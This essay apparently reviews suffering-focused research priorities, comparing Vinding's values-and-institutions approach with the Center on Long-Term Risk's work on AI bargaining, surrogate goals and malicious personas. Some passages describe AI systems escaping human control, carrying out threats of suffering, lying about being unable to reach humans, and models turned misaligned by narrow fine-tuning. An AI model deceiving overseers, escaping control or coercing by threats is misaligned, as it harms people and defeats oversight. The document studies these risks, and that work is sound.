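People who study the question disagree about whether the doubling of speed will lead to an explosion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the results rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because AI labor has already doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computing power. But he thinks such a shortage could still come later and considers a runaway acceleration far from inevitable. A weaker version of Vinding's argument, in which bottlenecks limit the acceleration after it has begun, could therefore still be right.

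Progress has also been uneven. In 2018, Vinding pointed out that AI systems had learned games by trial and error with quick, clear feedback, and he doubted this method would bring them much closer to the full range of human abilities. According to Newsroom America, METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

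Other evidence favors Vinding. Several companies are still building rival models, no single system has taken over, and the economy has not grown explosively. In the appendix to *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, Vinding gave less than a 10 percent chance that US or global economic output would more than double by 2027, and nothing so far suggests that his estimate was too low.

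Gloor, however, expects the sudden change only after AI can take over most of the work of improving itself, so ordinary growth before then does not refute him. Vinding answers that computers have been better than people at many useful tasks for decades. He argues in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* that if human thinking were the main bottleneck, growth should already be rising, but world economic growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. Commenters replied that slower population growth explains much of the decline, and that AI could still cause explosive growth by building far more factories and chips, even if each chip improved little.

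On balance, events have weakened Vinding's case against expecting fast AI progress more than his case against expecting a single dominant system. People who accepted his 2018 probabilities should now raise those that depend on fast progress. Faster progress also undermines his hope that a slow transition will leave plenty of time to learn what works.

### A middle position

The Center for Reducing Suffering considered the same question in an unsigned 2026 post, *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* Its case for focusing on AI resembles Gloor's but does not depend on a single system taking over. A group of states or companies could use AI to make harmful values permanent, or many AI systems that had escaped human control could make such values permanent themselves. AI might also enable vast suffering without any permanent change in values, for example by expanding factory farming.

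Recent progress has weakened some objections to putting AI first, such as doubts about whether current training methods can lead to human-level AI. The practical objections are harder to dismiss. Companies and governments have strong economic and strategic reasons to develop AI, so a small group of altruists may have little influence. AI already receives a lot of attention, which could make extra work on it less valuable than work on a neglected problem. And people who want to reduce suffering may not know what to do about AI even if they agree that it matters, because better alignment could make AI easier to misuse or lead to a near miss.

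The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests taking AI seriously without letting it dominate everything else. It favors general work that would be useful in many possible futures, such as building a community around suffering-focused AI governance, and research on neglected topics such as suffering in artificial minds and worst-case AI safety. But it also advises people to be ready to act more directly if necessary, because AI is developing quickly.

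## What Vinding and the Center on Long-Term Risk would do

Vinding and the Center on Long-Term Risk both want to prevent the worst outcomes, and neither treats ordinary alignment research as the main way to do it. Vinding favors worst-case AI safety, more attention to s-risks, concern for more kinds of beings, and better values and institutions. The Center on Long-Term Risk works mainly on two narrower problems: AI systems whose goals include causing harm, and conflict between powerful AI systems.

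### Why Vinding favors values and institutions

Part of the case for Vinding's broader approach is his conjecture that computing, data storage, space travel and other key technologies could come as close to their physical limits as is practical. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, he thinks such a future is perhaps more than 10 percent likely. Almost any goal is easier to reach with better tools, so people, AI systems and alien civilizations would all have reason to keep improving theirs. Nobody has to plan this, since ordinary demand for cheaper energy and faster computers has driven progress so far. If current growth continued, computing could reach its limits within about 250 years.

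Vinding argues that values and institutions face less pressure toward a single result than technology does, because many different values are compatible with the same technology. Two civilizations with equally good computers could use them for very different purposes. Computing power has risen for decades, while values and institutions have not moved in any clear direction. He tentatively concludes that pushing for better technology may have little long-term benefit, and that improving the values and institutions that will guide its use may make more sense.

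The argument counts against speeding up technology, but not against alignment, which also affects whose values guide the technology. DiGiovanni's guide adds that an intervention's effect has to last, so it isn't enough that values can be influenced. If values have drifted without direction for decades, they may drift again, and an improvement made today could disappear long before computing reaches its limits. Vinding's approach therefore needs a way to preserve improvements, such as laws that are hard to repeal.

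Vinding also has a strategy for people who don't know which danger is the most serious. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) summarizes it as keeping a safe distance from many worst cases at once by limiting the conditions that make them more likely, such as sadism among powerful people or escalating conflict. Ajantaival expects the greatest danger where several of these conditions occur together, and so recommends keeping all of them fairly low rather than trying to eliminate one. This makes sense if the first improvements are the easiest. If one condition were necessary for every s-risk and easy to remove, concentrating on it would be better.

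Worst-case AI safety applies the same caution to AI design, for example by training systems to avoid extremely harmful behavior even when other things have gone wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research on bargaining is a detailed example.

### How failed bargaining could cause suffering

An AI that threatens to create suffering might carry out the threat if a rival refuses to give in, so that others will believe its next threat. It might do this even if it had no wish to cause suffering. DiGiovanni compares the result to the suffering in human wars, which can also leave every side worse off than a deal would have.

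In its April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes how two AI systems could end up in such a conflict by accident. The systems are dividing a resource, and each can build a successor that will always demand 60 percent. Because each needs time to check what the other has done, both might lock in their demands before either finishes checking, and the demands would total 120 percent. An AI could instead promise to back down if the other had made an incompatible demand, but a rival that knew this could exploit the promise by demanding more.

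The Center on Long-Term Risk's proposed remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Formally, if *p* is the parties' original strategies, *f*(*p*) the changed ones and *u* a party's payoff, then *u*(*f*(*p*)) must be at least as high as *u*(*p*) for every party and every *p* under consideration. The parties don't have to agree on what a fair division would be.

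One such change is a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI aims to prevent suffering, and a rival might threaten to create a billion suffering minds. Before any bargaining begins, the AI's designers give it an extra goal of no moral importance, such as preventing the construction of large red cubes. They make it just as likely to give in to a threat to build cubes as to an equally credible threat to create suffering. If building cubes takes slightly fewer resources, the rival will threaten to do that instead. If the talks then fail, the rival builds cubes rather than creating a billion suffering minds, and neither side has gained much bargaining power.

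AIs could also agree on a less destructive fallback. In the agenda's example, one AI demands half of the influence over a future superintelligence's values, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Both could keep their demands but agree to fight for control without the device if talks fail. They could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war, although this would help the victims only if the simulation contained no minds that could suffer.

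Both remedies could fail. An AI that expects a harmless fallback may demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks, and its rivals might then refuse to take part. The parties could also disagree about which fallback to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues have proved that rational agents would accept a safe Pareto improvement under certain conditions, one of which is that each can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. It is unclear whether real AI systems could do this.

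Ordinary safety rules could also prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. A developer might forbid an AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, nobody could give that approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human. It thinks the added danger would be minimal, though a misaligned AI would have a reason to lie about being unable to reach anyone.

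### Preventing malicious AI

An AI that escaped control and enjoyed cruelty could be far worse than an indifferent one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore looks for ways to prevent sadism, spite and a desire to punish, even in otherwise misaligned systems. Its researchers study personas, groups of character traits that tend to occur together in a language model. Training a model to show one trait can bring out others from the same group.

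Several experiments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page show this. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated topics in up to half of cases, and some claimed that AI should enslave humans. Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and 15.9 percent of its answers to the original study's questions were misaligned.

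Tan, Woodruff and colleagues developed a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. They tell the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. In a simple test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. A model told to speak Spanish during training learned to use capitals but still answered in English later. The method also reduced the bad behavior caused by narrow training. However, researchers later found that prompts similar to the training instruction could bring the unwanted trait back.

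These experiments show that developers can accidentally create a hostile persona and can partly prevent one from forming. They are weaker evidence about s-risks, because a chatbot that gives cruel answers is very different from a powerful AI that pursues cruelty for years.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has few people for this work. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that the executive director left the post in January 2025 and that one of the two successors left in August. The center was seeking $400,000 for its 2026 budget. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the persona research would now focus on malevolent traits and that a staff shortage was holding back the work on bargaining. The center planned a four-week course in August to find more researchers. One more person could therefore make a larger difference here than in mainstream alignment research, if the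 methods work.

### Where the two programs overlap

DiGiovanni's guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk includes much of what Vinding recommends. It divides interventions into targeted ones, which block a specific route to an s-risk, and broad ones, which could help in many situations. Targeted interventions include research on AI conflict, coordination between AI companies so that they don't skip safety measures in a race, and better security against malevolent people who want to take over an AI system. Broad interventions include arguments against retribution, political institutions that encourage compromise, and research that future people could use when they know more about the dangers. DiGiovanni cites Vinding's work on several of these.

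The two organizations are also connected through Vinding's co-founder, Tobias Baumann, who was a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk in November 2025, according to its *Transparency* page.

The choice between the two kinds of work depends partly on how soon harmful conditions could become permanent. DiGiovanni thinks improving institutions is particularly useful if this is unlikely to happen soon, because such reforms take time. Fast AI progress therefore favors targeted work. But targeted work depends on correctly predicting how a disaster would happen, and a surrogate goal would not help animals on factory farms that people had chosen to expand.

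Wider moral concern is the riskiest item on Vinding's list, as he recognized in his 2018 essay *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering*. DiGiovanni, who cites the essay, explains that people who value the lives of animals or digital minds might create many more of them, some with miserable lives. An AI trained to care about more beings could also harm more of them in a near miss. Teaching people to prevent suffering is therefore safer than teaching them only to value more kinds of life.

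### Cooperation and moral uncertainty

Vinding's case for cooperation gives people who doubt that alignment reduces suffering a reason not to campaign against it. DiGiovanni, citing Vinding's *Why altruists should be cooperative*, imagines one group lobbying against space exploration to prevent s-risks while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both have wasted their money. They could instead have agreed on a plan to settle space with strong protections against suffering.

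A campaign against alignment would have the same problem. It would turn AI safety researchers into opponents, although worst-case AI safety needs their skills and their access to AI companies. People who cannot tell whether alignment work helps or harms would antagonize these researchers for no clear benefit.

Vinding has another reason for caution about extinction. In *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* (2021), he and Baumann point out that alien civilizations might also cause s-risks. If so, humanity could greatly reduce suffering in the universe as well as greatly increase it, so its survival might be good even on a suffering-focused view. Nobody knows whether such civilizations exist or what they value, so this possibility adds to the uncertainty but doesn't show that preventing extinction reduces suffering.

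Moral uncertainty is also a reason to favor work that people with different values can support. Ajantaival compares preventing extinction to buying more tickets in a lottery where some of the prizes are s-risks. People disagree about whether to buy more tickets, but nearly everyone would like to remove the worst prizes. DiGiovanni similarly argues that people with different moral views disagree about what is good but mostly agree that severe suffering is bad, so reducing s-risks can be sensible even for someone who doesn't consider it the top priority.

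MacAskill draws a different conclusion from moral uncertainty. He argues that people should prevent extinction first, so that humanity has time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that survival doesn't guarantee that time, because AI systems might take control, or people might settle distant parts of space before they have thought enough about this and then be too far apart to coordinate.

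Vinding also appeals to ordinary moral opinion. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) draws on studies by Caviola and colleagues (2022), who asked people to judge populations of happy and unhappy individuals. Participants tended to give suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, even when the researchers described the two as equally intense. The essay also relies on the common view, as DiGiovanni summarizes it, that each extra miserable life in a miserable population is just as bad as the one before, while extra happy lives add less and less value.

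This second pattern matters more for very large futures. Suppose the value of a happy population grows with the square root of its size, while the badness of a miserable one grows in direct proportion to its size. If both populations become a million times larger, the happy one becomes a thousand times better and the miserable one a million times worse. At that scale, preventing the miserable future could matter more even to someone who gave suffering little extra weight in small cases.

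The studies offer much less support for Vinding's own moral view that no amount of happiness could outweigh torture. They found that people give suffering only slightly more weight than happiness. People also struggle to imagine very large numbers, so the declining value they place on happy lives may reflect that difficulty rather than a considered belief. The findings suggest that many people could support work on s-risks, but they cannot show that the work deserves priority.

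### Whether cluelessness undermines the work

All these plans assume that people can tell whether their actions will reduce suffering. In a 2025 essay that Vinding quotes, DiGiovanni argues that they may be unable to, because an action taken today has countless effects over millions of years, and some of them could outweigh the intended one. If so, DiGiovanni writes, "our reason to work on EA causes is undermined", where EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

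In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, Vinding accepts the premise for the sake of argument. He imagines someone who has 95 percent confidence in a view that counts all consequences equally, however distant, and 5 percent in a scope-adjusted view, which counts only consequences that people can realistically estimate and influence. If the first view can't guide a decision because of cluelessness, the person can follow the second, which serves as what Vinding calls a "humble tiebreaker". Any confidence above zero in the second view would be enough.

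He gives several reasons for taking the smaller view seriously. Most people would help someone in agony nearby without first working out the effects over the next million years. It also seems unfair to hold people responsible for consequences they cannot deliberately influence. And a moral theory that leaves its followers unable to act during an atrocity is hard to accept as the whole truth.

But the tiebreaker also gives influence to any other minor view that has clear implications for what to do, such as the view that human survival matters most. If these views conflict, a person still has to decide how much weight each deserves.

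Vinding illustrates the scope-adjusted view with two toy models. In the first, population grows steadily and an exponential discount gives later effects less weight, so 99 percent of the value that people can influence falls within the next 700 years. In the second, which uses a different discount and assumes faster growth from space settlement, nearly all of that value falls within 10,000 years.

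The discount rate largely determines these horizons. If value at time *t* is proportional to *t* × *e*^(−*rt*), the share within the first *T* years is 1 − (1 + *rT*)*e*^(−*rT*). This share reaches 99 percent when *rT* is about 6.6, so a 700-year horizon requires a discount rate of about 0.95 percent a year, and halving the rate doubles the horizon. Vinding presents the models only as examples of what a limited scope could look like, and they are not evidence that anyone can predict events 700 years ahead.

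Some AI work fits within either horizon, such as preventing a war between AI systems this century or protecting digital workers over the next few hundred years. Much of the suffering in the largest s-risks would fall outside both, because even light takes 10,000 years to cross about a tenth of the Milky Way. People's ability to assess the consequences at all is a more important limit. They may be able to judge that a less sadistic AI is better than a more sadistic one, but alignment is harder to assess because it is unclear whether human control means less suffering.

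DiGiovanni's guide describes a possible way around this limit. If an event in the near future could make conditions permanent, people would only have to predict that event, not everything after it. But they would still need to know which permanent conditions contain more suffering, and people already disagree about that when they compare human and AI control.

Vinding's reply therefore most clearly supports near-term work, such as reducing factory farming. Vinding notes that Tomasik devotes at least 40 percent of his resources to short-term efforts, and that Jesse Clifton, a former director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks focusing on what people can assess probably means focusing on the near term. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé propose setting aside the consequences people are clueless about, and they also find that this favors near-term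 work.

Vinding has another argument that could support long-term work. As Ajantaival summarizes it, people in business, politics and games can often identify good strategies even when they cannot predict outcomes. Promoting cooperation might be one such strategy. The comparison is imperfect because a chess player learns from thousands of finished games, but nobody has seen how a civilization's long-term future turns out. Vinding's separate appeal to virtue doesn't require prediction, but compassion alone isn't enough to decide whether to work on AI or on animal welfare.

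### The Center for Reducing Suffering's turn to AI and space

The Center for Reducing Suffering has recently chosen subjects closer to those of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Its earlier research themes were suffering-focused ethics, the overall strategic situation and the search for good interventions. In late 2025, it listed an introductory fellowship for new researchers as its first aim for the following year (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). By December 2026, it expected AI and space to be especially important in its near-term work.

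Its case for suffering-focused AI governance starts with the ways AI could increase suffering even under human control, for example by intensifying conflicts or concentrating political power. Governments and companies already propose rules on AI for reasons such as national security and economic stability. Researchers in the new field would ask whether these rules also reduce suffering and how to change them if they don't. They would also study what current proposals often neglect, including animals and artificial minds that may be able to suffer.

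The plans are still at an early stage. The Center for Reducing Suffering has published a set of open questions on AI and space, and a working group called the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange is due to start in January 2027. The center is also trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. Even one would be a large addition, since the center has the equivalent of about three full-time staff.

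The organization's plans are not evidence that Vinding now puts AI first or thinks alignment work reduces suffering, because they also depend on other staff and donors, and they concern governance more than alignment. The attention to space does fit his 2018 warning about human-led settlement.
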